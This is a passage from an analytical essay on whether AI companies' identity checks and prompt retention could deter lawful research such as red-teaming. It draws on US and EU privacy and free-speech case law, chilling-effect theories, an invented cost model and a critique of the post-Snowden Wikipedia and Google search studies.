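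| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content in late 2025, affecting 84 accounts. Anthropic received only two requests for content and 20 for other account data from July to December 2025, the latest period in its list of reports as of July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It provided data for both content requests and seven of the others.

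Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so the chance that a government will ask about any given user is very low. The chance may differ for penetration testers, but the reports don't break requests down by occupation or suspected offence, so they don't show whether researchers are over-represented. They also leave out cases where police read the chats on a suspect's phone, as in a vandalism investigation that the Congressional Research Service describes.

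### What remains of the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police normally need a warrant to carry one out. For decades, the third-party doctrine let the government obtain business records without one. In United States v. Miller (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank. In Smith v. Maryland (1979), it applied the same rule to the phone numbers a person dials. If courts applied the doctrine in full, the Fourth Amendment would not protect anything a user types into Claude.

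Carpenter v. United States (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police had obtained records of which phone masts a suspect's phone had connected to, and the Court held that they needed a warrant because the records revealed so much and people don't really choose to share them when they use a mobile phone. The majority called its decision narrow.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police got a geofence warrant for phones within 150 metres during one hour. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more detailed movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, even though the data on Chatrie covered only two hours and he had switched on the location feature himself.

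Five of the six joined Justice Kagan's reasoning, and two parts of it help AI users. Kagan wrote that people don't share private information with a company, in the sense that matters, "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She also compared the location log to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably see as their own even on Google's servers. A chatbot conversation seems much more like a document than a location log does. Justice Gorsuch reached the same result through property law, relying partly on Chatrie's right to edit, export and delete his data. That argument would help protect prompts if the user's contract gives similar rights. It would give less protection to a risk score or an internal flag, which the user may never have seen.

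Chatrie concerns location, and Suarez and Mieczkowski warn lawyers against treating it as more than that. They think Warshak, the email case, is the better authority for chat logs, and that Chatrie weakens the government's standard reply to Warshak. State courts have disagreed about search history, the nearest equivalent to chat logs. Colorado's Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in search history in 2023 and called for special care because searching involves free expression. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, notes that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2025 that people generally can't expect privacy in unprotected Google searches. After Chatrie, that ruling looks harder to defend as a reading of the federal Constitution.

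I think the government now likely needs a warrant to obtain prompts, but it may not need one to obtain users' names. The Court continued to distinguish revealing data from "telephone numbers and bank records", and a verified name or a payment record seems to belong in the second category.

The justices also left the validity of the geofence warrant itself to a lower court, so the law on reverse warrants remains unsettled. Justice Jackson would have found parts of the warrant invalid, and pointed out that the officers first wanted full data on all 19 people and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Winning the argument may not help a defendant, because courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant later found defective. Justice Alito, dissenting, put Chatrie's chances of excluding the evidence at "virtually zero".

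### When deterrence has won in court

The law discussed so far concerns searches, but a researcher who gives up a project because her AI use is recorded may never be searched. Her complaint belongs under the First Amendment, which protects speech, association and the right to receive information.

Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965) is the closest precedent in her favour. Congress had told the Post Office to hold back unsealed foreign mail that officials considered communist propaganda, and to deliver it only if the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck the rule down without dissent. It thought the card was almost certain to deter people, especially those in sensitive jobs such as teaching, who might fear for their livelihoods. Although the Post Office had already stopped keeping a list of people who wanted such mail, the Court found that having to identify oneself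 to an official to read something was enough of a burden.

In NAACP v. Alabama (1958), the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not compel the civil rights organisation to disclose its membership rolls. The NAACP had shown that members whose names had come out before had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Court went further and did not require proof that each group's donors faced reprisals. California had required charities to file the names of their major donors. The state collected these from tens of thousands of charities, seldom used them to start investigations, and had accidentally put many of them online. The Court struck down the whole requirement by six votes to three because it demanded far more than the state's interest in catching fraud could justify.

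A ruling in April 2026 made it easier to bring such cases early. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women and does not provide abortions. He sought donors' names, phone numbers, addresses and employers, according to *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, the Iowa Legislature's summary for state lawmakers. Lower federal courts threw out First Choice's challenge because no state court had yet ordered the nonprofit to comply.

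The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower courts. It held that First Choice was injured when it received the demand and could sue without waiting for a state court to enforce it (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Kelley Drye (2026) traces that holding to the NAACP and Bonta decisions. The justices decided only whether First Choice could sue and sent the case back to the appeals court, so New Jersey may still argue that it needs the names.

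### When deterrence has lost

In Laird v. Tatum (1972), activists challenged the US Army's collection of information on civilian protesters, saying it discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to hear the claim, because a "subjective chill" is no substitute for a specific present harm or a threat of specific future harm. It explained that earlier plaintiffs had won where the government was regulating them, forbidding something or compelling them to act, whereas the Army had only been watching.

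In Clapper v. Amnesty International USA (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They talked to the kind of people the government might target, and some had started flying overseas to meet contacts in person. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four because they couldn't show that interception was "certainly impending". It also held that they couldn't create a right to sue by spending money to avoid a harm that might never come.

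Under that reasoning, if a red-teamer buys an expensive computer to run an open-weight model because she fears the FBI will read her prompts, a federal court would probably call the expense and the change in her work self-inflicted, even though both are real. Someone who objected only to an employer's name appearing on the government's list of GPT-5.6 customers would face much the same difficulty.

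In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), adults challenged a Texas law that required websites with a substantial amount of sexual material to check that visitors were adults, for example with a government document. They argued that this would scare them away from material they had a right to see. The Supreme Court considered this argument but upheld the law six to three. It reasoned that the state may keep such material from children, that a ban for children implies some way of checking age, and that the burden on adults was incidental. It also observed that embarrassment about pornography had never exempted the industry from regulation.

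### A hypothetical five-year retention law

Even if Congress required every AI company to verify its users' legal names and keep their prompts and the model's answers for five years, officials would still need a subpoena for the names and a warrant for the prompts.

Someone could certainly sue. AI companies would face compliance costs and the threat of penalties, and a user who had to hand over a passport to keep her account could point to a legal command that applied to her. Laird would not bar her suit, because she would be challenging compulsion and not just surveillance. Clapper would be a serious obstacle if she complained only that an agency might one day read her file.

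Her weakest argument is that the record itself is an unconstitutional search. In California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974), the Court upheld a law that made banks identify their customers and keep copies of their cheques, because the government still needed legal process to see them. Whalen v. Roe (1977) is even closer on its facts. New York kept a state computer file of everyone prescribed certain dangerous drugs and stored the prescription forms for five years. The Court accepted that the file had discouraged some patients from getting medicine they needed, but unanimously upheld it. Evidence that some people stay away is therefore not enough by itself to strike down a record-keeping law.

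A government lawyer would rely on those two cases, and I think they would probably persuade courts to uphold a law that covered only names and left them with the companies. They are less persuasive about prompts. A prescription form records a transaction, whereas a prompt is something the user wrote, often while working out an idea, and Chatrie gives courts a reason to treat it as the user's own paper. The law would also stop companies from doing as Google did and storing data so that they can't hand it over.

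She would do better to argue under the First Amendment that the law covers far too much. It would store everyone's homework, medical questions and draft love letters under their real names to help investigate a small number of crimes. Bonta supports that objection, but the case concerned freedom of association, and a lone researcher questioning a chatbot isn't associating with anybody. A red-teaming collective with shared accounts would fit the precedent better.

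Lamont supports the researcher's right to read, but this law would require her to identify herself to a company rather than a postal official, and it would apply to every subject. Congress could answer the Bonta objection by covering only requests about subjects such as pathogens and software exploits. That would make the law more like the one struck down in Lamont, because the government would be singling out disfavoured subjects and asking who was interested in them. A court might still uphold the narrower law because of the harm a pathogen could do, though it would most burden the researchers it was most likely to deter.

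Paxton supports checking an identity document before granting access, but it is weak authority for storing that document with five years of conversations. The decision rested on the state's power to keep sexual material from children, and most of what people ask AI models for is lawful for anyone to read. The Texas statute also prohibited whoever checked a visitor's identity from keeping the identifying information.

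Two changes would make the law much easier to challenge. If officials could read prompts without a warrant, challengers could rely directly on Warshak and Chatrie. If companies had to send names and prompts to a federal agency, the government would hold a compulsory list of the kind at issue in Bonta, along with what each person had asked. An affected organisation could then cite First Choice to support suing as soon as the demand arrived.

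### The European rule

In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a directive that made phone and internet companies keep data on who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content, for between six months and two years. The Court held that retention alone interfered with the rights to privacy and data protection, whether or not it inconvenienced anyone. It added that keeping data without telling people was likely to make them feel under constant surveillance, which is much the same feeling that American judges in Laird had not counted as an injury.

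The Court struck down the directive because it covered practically everybody, including people with no link to serious crime, and made no exception for those bound by professional secrecy. It also didn't require a court or independent body to approve access. The five-year AI law would share the first two defects, keep records at least two and a half times as long, and store content, which the directive excluded. The Court relied on that exclusion when it found that the directive did not destroy the essence of the right to privacy. Judges could therefore reject a law that stored everyone's prompts on that ground, without weighing its benefits.

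Later rulings have made exceptions. In La Quadrature du Net (2020), the Court allowed governments to order general retention for a limited time when there is a serious, present or foreseeable threat to national security. It also let them require companies to keep data on users' civil identity to fight crime in general. Those cases concerned communications providers, and a government might argue that a chatbot company isn't one. A European law that covered only verified names would have a fair chance of being upheld, but it would probably fail if it also required companies to keep five years of prompts.

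## How a record can deter lawful research

Legal scholars have offered several explanations for why someone would give up lawful work because of a record, and these explanations suggest different remedies. A researcher who fears wrongful punishment might want a firm legal promise, while one who hates being watched might care more about how soon the company deletes her prompts.

### Fear of wrongful punishment

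American lawyers still rely on legal theorist Frederick Schauer's account of why people avoid lawful conduct, in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). Schauer argues that because courts make mistakes, someone who knows that her conduct is lawful must still allow for the chance that a court will decide otherwise. Vague rules increase that chance, and defending a case costs money even if she wins, so she avoids some lawful acts close to the legal boundary. According to *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022), Schauer regarded the subject as a branch of decision theory.

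The Supreme Court had described the same mechanism in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964). Alabama's libel law required critics of officials to guarantee the truth of every factual claim. The Court reasoned that critics would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", withholding even true criticism if they doubted they could prove it or feared the expense of trying. A red-teamer has a similar problem because her log is poor evidence of good faith.

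Schauer distinguished the deterrence of lawful activity from benign deterrence, in which the law discourages what it is entitled to punish. A record tied to a user's name may do both, because it may deter an extortionist, as intended, but also a tester who types the same requests.

On Schauer's account, a record matters if it makes a wrongful accusation more likely or harder to answer. Schauer had in mind fines, prison, civil liability and the loss of government benefits, but the reasoning applies just as well when a company closes a tester's account.

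### Being watched while thinking

In *The First Amendment as Criminal Procedure* (2007), the privacy scholar Daniel Solove argued that government information gathering can itself affect freedom of speech, association and religion. Penney explains that, for Solove, people may avoid an activity because they expect it to put them on a watch list or because embarrassing information might leak, even if they don't fear a conviction. Solove also compared widespread surveillance to pollution, which can damage a whole society even when each source does little harm.

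A terrorism scholar who asks a model to explain a recruitment video probably has little reason to fear prosecution, but she might still worry that she would lose a job if a log of her request leaked.

Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argued in *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013) that watching people while they read, think and talk things over privately can stop them from trying out new or controversial ideas. He called the freedom to do this unobserved "intellectual privacy". He also warned that surveillance gives the watcher power over the watched, including opportunities for blackmail and discrimination.

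Richards's argument applies better to chat logs than to most records, because the logs contain half-formed questions and bad ideas that a researcher would drop before publishing. A red-teamer may be happy to publish the fortieth prompt, which worked, but not want anyone to read the 39 that failed.

### Conformity without legal risk

Kaminski and Witnov noted in *The Conforming Effect* (2015) that a growing number of scholars attribute chilling effects to more than the threat of overbroad enforcement. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar and empirical researcher, has taken this idea furthest, arguing that when people feel observed or don't know what the rules allow, they do what they think others would do or expect of them.

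Penney draws on an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who put people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary but appeared to move. People's answers varied when they were alone but became similar when they answered aloud in groups of three. They kept to the group's answer when Sherif later tested them alone. Penney thinks that when a law is unclear, people similarly fall back on the general norm of obeying the law and avoid an act that might be illegal, without necessarily estimating their chance of punishment.

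Penney developed the theory in his 2025 book, *Chilling Effects*. Its introduction, *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* (Penney, 2025), lists four factors that produce chilling effects: observation, uncertainty, personalisation, and the power and authority behind the threat. He argues that these threats compound and that people can conform without realising it. An identity check on an AI account could involve all four factors. The company stores the user's prompts, leaves her unsure how long it will keep her passport scan, puts her legal name on the account and may have to answer to the government.

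Part of the evidence for this theory is shaky. Penney cites experiments in which a picture of eyes made people behave more honestly or conventionally. He acknowledges that two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, found no effect on generosity, but he also cites later work that supports an effect in some settings. Even if the effect is real, a picture of eyes is very different from a company's stored record of prompts.

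He also argues that deterrence is a weak explanation because people seldom know the law or weigh costs as the theory assumes. One review he cites put the effects of deterrence at "modest to negligible". But much of that research concerns people deciding whether to commit crimes. A security researcher who reads the terms of service before each project and knows colleagues who have received legal threats may weigh the risks far more carefully than they do.

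### Where the accounts disagree

Penney's main evidence against Schauer is his own study of Wikipedia. Page views of articles on terrorism fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Reading the articles was legal and Penney found no reports of arrests for it, so he concludes that fear of legal harm can't explain the fall. I think this goes too far. The study is better evidence that people react to surveillance than of why they react. A reader might have feared that an investigator would misread an innocent interest, and Penney accepts elsewhere in the same paper that surveillance can deter people by raising the risk of a false accusation.

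A reminder would be a cleaner test. Suppose an AI company puts a notice above the chat box reminding verified testers that it stores prompts under their names. Testers who are weighing the risks learn nothing new from the notice and should carry on as before. If Penney is right, the notice should make testers more cautious because it makes them feel observed.

The theories also predict different effects from a law that protected testers from prosecution but let companies keep storing prompts. Schauer's account implies that testers would lose much of their fear. Solove and Richards would expect some fear to remain, because the log could still leak and a stranger could still read a tester's unfinished thoughts. On Penney's account, the effect would depend largely on whether respected colleagues began testing openly.

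The theories may also lead to different predictions about who stops first. Deterrence theory suggests that a hobbyist without a lawyer would give up sooner than a virologist with her university's support, because the hobbyist has more to fear from an accusation. But Penney says that people conform to their own group's norms, even when those norms favour bolder behaviour. If the hobbyist's friends admire a good jailbreak, she may carry on, while the virologist may drop a subject that her colleagues consider improper.

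Both theories imply that a personal threat deters more than a general one. Penney surveyed people about a vague internet statute, surveillance and a legal threat addressed to them, and found that the statute chilled them least and the personal threat most. He fitted a "chilling effects curve" to the answers, but three levels of personalisation are too few to show much about its shape. The order of the results doesn't favour conformity over deterrence, since someone who receives a legal threat has good reason to think that punishment has become more likely.

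### A simple model of the decision

Deterrence is the easier theory to put into numbers. Penney cites a 1974 article by Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner, who wrote that a vague criminal law can burden the expression of ideas with an expected punishment cost. Applied to AI research, the idea is that a researcher goes ahead with a project if

B > c + pL

Here B is her private benefit from the project, such as pay, credit or satisfied curiosity, and c is the burden of verification, including her time and her unease about handing over a passport. The chance that the record leads to harm is p, and L is the loss if it does, such as legal bills or a damaged career.

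The following figures are invented. Suppose the private benefits of possible projects are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, and L is $30,000. At first c is $20 and p is 0.1 percent, so pL is $30 and researchers drop every project worth less than $50 to them. A new identity rule then raises c to $30 and p to 0.3 percent.

| Invented case | c | p | pL | Benefit needed | Projects dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
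| Before the rule | $20 | 0.1% | $30 | $50 | 5% |
| Only c rises | $30 | 0.1% | $30 | $60 | 6% |
| Only p rises | $20 | 0.3% | $90 | $110 | 11% |
| Both rise | $30 | 0.3% | $90 | $120 | 12% |

Most of the increase comes from p, even though harm remains very unlikely. A company that made its check quicker but did nothing about researchers' fears would address only the smaller part of the increase. The result also depends on benefits being spread evenly. If many projects were worth between $50 and $120 to the people doing them, the rule would stop far more than an extra 7 percent.

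Penney would object that people don't reason like this. The model can include part of his theory if we add another deterrent, the discomfort of doing what one's colleagues avoid. A legal promise might bring p close to zero without affecting that discomfort. In a group that admires jailbreaks, colleagues' opinions could even encourage the research.

### Private benefit and public value

In the example, the rule stops only projects worth between $50 and $120 to the researcher, but those projects may be worth far more to everyone else. Suppose a tester would gain $80 from spending an evening checking whether last year's fix for a jailbreak still works. If the fix has a one in ten chance of having failed, and her report would then prevent $50,000 of damage, the check has an expected public value of $5,000. She still doesn't run it, because her $80 gain is less than $120.

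If public value were unrelated to private benefit, the public would lose about 7 percent of the value of all possible projects under the rule. The loss would be smaller if the most important findings also brought the largest bounties, and larger if much of the valuable work was dull and unpaid, like rechecking old fixes or testing languages that few customers use. Volunteers are likely to leave before contractors, who get a fee and already have permission.

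### Uncertainty about the risk

A researcher decides using her own estimate of p, and she has little to base it on. If the true figure were 0.3 percent, harm would follow about one project in 333, so most people would have to rely on stories rather than experience to judge the rate. If one widely shared story about a tester losing her job convinced everyone that p was 1 percent, the benefit needed would rise to $330 and researchers would drop a third of projects, even though the real risk hadn't changed.

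Doubt about p alone makes no difference to someone who cares only about averages. If she thinks 0.1 percent and 0.5 percent are equally likely, she can use 0.3 percent and will still need a benefit of $120. Many people are more cautious when they don't know the odds, and someone who planned for 0.5 percent would need $180. In a 1984 article that Penney cites, John Calfee and Richard Craswell argued that people facing unpredictable liability reduce their risk by doing more than the law requires.

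Secrecy can deter research even when the real risk is low. Companies' reports on government requests don't count researchers separately, so a tester who overestimates the risk can't easily find out that she is wrong. A company could publish how many verified testers it had banned or reported by mistake, which would reassure testers if the number were low but justifiably deter more of them if it were high.

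### Five ways to respond

In the model, a researcher can only go ahead or stop, but in practice she has more options. If she stops, the work won't get done unless someone else does it. Few people will notice, because researchers rarely announce projects they didn't do.

A red-teamer may narrow her topic rather than drop the work. Norton (2025) observes in *Fear and Free Speech* that speakers who fear government punishment often express themselves less or differently. A red-teamer who had planned to test whether a model would help with pathogens might test whether she can make it insult people. She would still publish a paper, so counting papers would miss the change. Penney's theory suggests that this response should be common, since people who conform often do something more conventional instead of falling silent.

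A researcher who moves to an unrecorded tool, such as an open-weight model on her own computer, avoids the risk of harm from a record, but she has to pay for hardware and may get a worse answer. The company whose tool she left can't tell whether she moved to another tool or stopped the research.

A red-teamer might also run her tests and keep the results to herself. By then she has already verified her identity and left a log, so she only has to weigh the extra risk of reporting against the credit she would get. If she reports, the company will know exactly which stored prompts to look at. Suppose she expects $40 worth of credit and thinks reporting would add 0.2 percentage points to p. With L at $30,000, the extra expected loss is $60, so she doesn't report the flaw and it stays open. She might report it if she thought doing so would show that her forty requests had an honest purpose.

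Finally, she can accept the record and carry on, perhaps because she needs the model too much to leave. If verification gets her past refusals, her B rises and she may do more research than before.

### How a name can protect a tester

Identification may lower p. A company that sees only anonymous requests for attack code has to guess who sent them. If it knows that the account belongs to a penetration tester who described her project last month, a reviewer can check her explanation before banning her.

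p is the chance that her work attracts attention multiplied by the chance that someone then mistakes her for an attacker. In another invented example, the company flags 2 percent of testers' projects and wrongly treats one in 20 of those as hostile, so p is 0.1 percent. With names and stated purposes on file, it makes that mistake in only one in 100 flagged projects, and p falls to 0.02 percent. If L is still $30,000 and the check raises c from $20 to $30, the benefit needed falls from $50 to $36. Researchers would then carry out more projects than before.

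A name can also make a mistake more damaging, because a named tester whom the company wrongly reports to the police may lose much more than an account. If L rises to $150,000 in the same example, the benefit needed becomes $60, slightly higher than before the check.

A passport alone can't protect a researcher from being mistaken for an attacker. Her employer's authorisation, a project description or a history of careful reports would help, but an independent tester may have little of this evidence. Attackers also pose as researchers, so the AI company can't believe everyone who describes an honest project. Even if the company accepts her explanation, an official who later obtains the log isn't bound by that judgment and may interpret the log differently.

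### Data that would separate the responses

A company can use its records to distinguish some of these responses, but the records don't show whether a researcher who no longer appears in them gave up her work or took it elsewhere.

| Response | Prompts in the company's logs | Flaw reports to the company | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Fall | Fall | What she had planned to do |
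| Narrowing the topic | Move to safer subjects | Move to safer subjects | Her original plan |
| Moving to unrecorded tools | Fall | Probably fall | Her work on other models |
| Testing without reporting | Stay about the same | Fall | Flaws she found and kept quiet about |
| Accepting the record | Stay the same or rise | Stay the same or rise | Whether she had noticed the record |

Comparing verified users with everyone else would be misleading, because companies ask some people for documents when their activity looks suspicious, while others volunteer to get more access. A company that planned to extend its checks could instead choose at random which testers to ask first, then compare them with those still waiting. Independent researchers could record both groups' planned projects beforehand and, some months later, ask the testers in confidence which tools they had used and what had happened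 to the projects.

Unreported findings are harder to count. To estimate them, a company could plant a known flaw in a test version of its model, recruit testers, and compare the logs of who triggered the flaw with the reports it received. The people most afraid of having their use recorded would probably refuse to join, so the study would tend to underestimate deterrence. An anonymous survey might reach some of them, but nobody could check their answers against the logs.

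The same kind of trial could help explain why people change their behaviour. Testers would be randomly assigned to see accurate figures on how often records had harmed testers, only a reminder that the company stores prompts under their names, or no message. If the figures changed their behaviour, that would suggest they were weighing risks. If the reminder changed the behaviour of people who already knew about the storage, that would favour Penney's theory. The trial would have to track what testers did as well as what they said, because in his theory people can conform without noticing.

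## Evidence from the public's reading, searching and posting

Most measurements of how people behave when they think they are being watched come from the general public. Many use Edward Snowden's June 2013 leaks about the National Security Agency (NSA) as a starting point. The leaks are useful to researchers because the surveillance had been running for years, so they mainly changed how much the public knew about it.

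### Wikipedia articles on terrorism

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly visits to 48 English-language Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, which totaled more than 81 million views. He took the topics from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, including "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "eco-terrorism". He used the list to identify subjects that officials plainly cared about, and didn't assume that readers knew about it.

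To check that the topics worried people, Penney had 415 internet users rate them from 1 to 5. When asked how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring online activity, the users gave an average rating of 2.62. Penney considers this noteworthy because it was higher than their other ratings. But it is below the midpoint of the scale, so the typical rater leaned slightly towards reading the article anyway.

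Average monthly views fell 19 percent, from about 2.78 million before the leaks to 2.25 million afterwards. A simple average can't show when the fall happened, so Penney used an interrupted time series, which takes regular measurements before and after an event and tests whether the level or trend changed at that point. The method uses the earlier measurements to estimate what would have happened without the event, so it can't by itself separate the event's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time.

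Penney's model was

V = a + bt + cA + ds

where V is the month's total views and t counts the months from the start of the study. A is 0 before the leaks and 1 after them, and s counts the months since the leaks. The starting level is a, and b is the monthly growth before June 2013. The number c measures the sudden change in June, and d measures how much the monthly growth changed afterwards.

With all 48 articles included, monthly views fell suddenly by about 995,000, a third of May's total, and the trend didn't change significantly. But two wars in Gaza had distorted the figures. The article on Hamas normally had about 72,000 views a month, but it had 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014. When Penney removed it, the sudden fall shrank to about 694,000 views, or 24 percent, and the trend changed from a gain of 41,421 views a month to a loss of 26,092. He had a good reason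 to remove the article, but his evidence for a lasting decline, rather than a single drop, depends on removing it.

Wikipedia as a whole also lost readers that month. Penney therefore compared the terrorism articles with other groups of articles, and repeated some calculations with a correction for the fact that neighbouring months tend to be similar.

| Articles | Fall in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
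|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | 24% | Yes |
| 30 on terrorism that raters found most sensitive | 26%, or 25% corrected | Yes |
| 23 on domestic security | 19%, or 7% corrected | No |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

A group of the site's most popular articles also showed no significant fall. Penney concludes that readers avoided alarming subjects but kept reading about mundane ones. The infrastructure articles support this conclusion well, but the security articles are less clear. Their 19 percent fall was not statistically significant, but it was only seven points smaller than the fall for the sensitive terrorism articles. With the correction, the gap grows to 18 points. The share of the fall that surveillance might explain therefore depends heavily on the comparison group and the statistical method.

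### The Boston bombing and the summer

When the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA, it used Penney as an expert witness. The Justice Department paid the statistician Alan Salzberg $560 an hour to critique his study. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, had already praised the study's "methodological diligence".

Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, pointed out that total views of the 47 articles peaked in April 2013 and began falling in May, before the Snowden leaks in June. The Boston Marathon bombing took place in April. Around that time, views of the article on jihad more than doubled, and views of the one on ammonium nitrate, which the press had linked to the bomb, also jumped. If the bombing raised readership in April and interest then faded, the decline could appear as an effect of the leaks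 in a model that allows only one break, in June. Salzberg moved the break to April and then to May, and found a significant change each time.

Penney (2019) responded in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* by testing which month best fitted the data as the break point. He left out one month's figure, fitted the model to the rest, measured its error on the omitted month, and repeated this for every month. A break in June gave a lower error than breaks in March, April and May in 46 of 48 comparisons, and the other two were close. Removing the articles on jihad and ammonium nitrate made no difference.

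This is a good answer to the claim that any month would work equally well as the break. It is a weaker answer to the claim that the bombing explains the result, because every model he compared has a single break and none includes a burst of interest that fades. The bombing probably also led people to read "terrorism" and "improvised explosive device", which stayed in his data.

Summer could explain part of the drop in views, because six of the 15 months after the leaks were summer months, compared with three of the 17 before them. Salzberg found significantly fewer views in summer, but two of the three summers came after the leaks, so a real chilling effect would also have lowered the summer figures. His better evidence is that views also dipped in the summer of 2012, a year before the leaks. Penney saw no reason to expect people to read less about terrorism in summer than in spring.

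Some of Salzberg's other objections are weak. He noted that 35 of the 48 articles had reached their highest monthly total before May 2013, but one busy week of news can produce an article's peak, and its traffic could still have dropped in June. He also complained that only half the monthly totals fell inside the 95 percent confidence band on Penney's graph. Such a band normally shows uncertainty about the trend line, so 95 percent of the individual months need not fall inside it.

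### The choice of articles

Penney added up the views of all the articles he studied, so the most popular ones, on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, count the most. When Salzberg used those four as examples, Penney objected that raters had found them among the least sensitive on the list, with scores between 1.71 and 1.85. He was right, but the objection also counts against his own headline figure, which depends heavily on articles that few people would be afraid to open.

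The narrower sets are better evidence. Raters gave their highest scores to "improvised explosive device", "dirty bomb", "car bomb" and "ammonium nitrate", and Penney reports that views of all four rose until June 2013, dropped abruptly and then declined. The 23 most sensitive articles together followed the same pattern. If people feared surveillance, the most alarming subjects would lose the most readers. But fading public interest in a bombing would have the same effect, because three of those four articles are about bombs and the fourth is about a bomb ingredient.

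The keyword list also dated from 2011. Salzberg observed that it included al-Qaeda but not the Islamic State, whose article averaged more than 600,000 views a month from July 2015, more than any of the 48 articles. Readers may have switched to reading about newer groups, which could explain a slow decline but not a sudden drop in one month.

The comparison groups were also trending differently from the terrorism articles before the leaks. Until June 2013, views of the terrorism articles were rising, while those of the security articles were flat and those of the infrastructure articles were falling. A good comparison group would have followed the same trend as the terrorism articles until the leaks and diverged only afterwards. Because these groups had already diverged, the difference after the leaks is weaker evidence than it appears in the table.

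Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, also ran Penney's model on the articles separately instead of on their total. The estimated effects were the same but less certain, and some were no longer statistically significant. He argued that adding the articles together had hidden real differences between them and made the result look more certain than it was.

### How long the fall lasted

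Penney suggested that the chill might be permanent. His data stopped 14 months after the leaks, and Salzberg extended them to November 2018, with a ten-month gap in 2014 and 2015. In many of the later months, the average article had as many views as in the peak months before the leaks.

Penney replied that the later figures included mobile views and his own did not. Mobile readers added more than 100,000 views to the Hamas article in May 2018 alone. Salzberg then adjusted the earlier data for mobile views and still found the later numbers at about the level of 2012 to 2014. This leaves little support for a permanent chill, but it doesn't prove that the chill had gone, because terrorist attacks in the intervening years would have brought readers back whatever they thought of the NSA.

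According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*, the judge ruled against Wikimedia in December 2019 because it hadn't produced enough evidence that the NSA was monitoring its communications. So the court never had to choose between the two experts' accounts of readers' behaviour.

Readership of the alarming articles probably fell further that summer than readership of Wikipedia in general. Surveillance could plausibly have caused some of the difference, but 24 percent overestimates its effect, because the figure includes the site-wide fall and probably some of the decline as interest in the Boston Marathon bombing faded.

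### Google searches

Typing a search resembles using a chatbot more than reading an encyclopedia does. Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries before and after the leaks. They had people rate the terms for sensitivity and distinguished searches that might cause trouble with the government from those that would be embarrassing if a friend found out. Penney later borrowed their keyword list and their use of raters.

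Tucker's own summary, published in April 2014 in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), put the fall in the United States at about 5 percent. A later version of the paper reported a fall of roughly 10 percent for the search terms that raters thought most likely to get someone into trouble with the government. The two figures cover different groups of terms, so seeing only one could easily mislead a reader about the size of the effect.

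The Google study has an advantage over the Wikipedia study because it covers several countries. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, described a small but definite change in the United States and none in the other countries. A worldwide shift in people's interests would probably have shown up elsewhere too. The lack of change abroad is still a little odd, since American law gave foreigners less protection from the NSA than it gave Americans. Perhaps people fear a government that can arrest them more than one that can only read their searches. News coverage may also have been heavier in the United States.

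StatsChat called headlines about Americans giving up forbidden words "a wild exaggeration" and noted a similar fall in other categories of search, which makes it harder to attribute the fall to the government in particular. Google Trends also publishes an index of a term's share of all searches, not the number of searches. If people search for "dirty bomb" as often as before but search for everything else more, the index falls even though nobody has been deterred.

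The effect also seems to have been brief. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that the searches returned to their normal pace a few months after the first leaks. People either stopped worrying or stopped thinking about surveillance once the story left the news. Users might likewise forget a passport check they completed when opening an AI account, but a warning shown at every session might be harder to forget.

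### Willingness to speak

Counts of page views and searches can't show what people were thinking. Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher at Wayne State University, came closer with an experiment that asked them directly. She surveyed American adults about their politics and reminded some of them that the government might be monitoring what they did online. She then showed participants a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State in Iraq and asked how willing they would be to give their opinion. Published accounts differ on the sample size. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* gives 255 participants, and Social Science Space (2016) gives 224.

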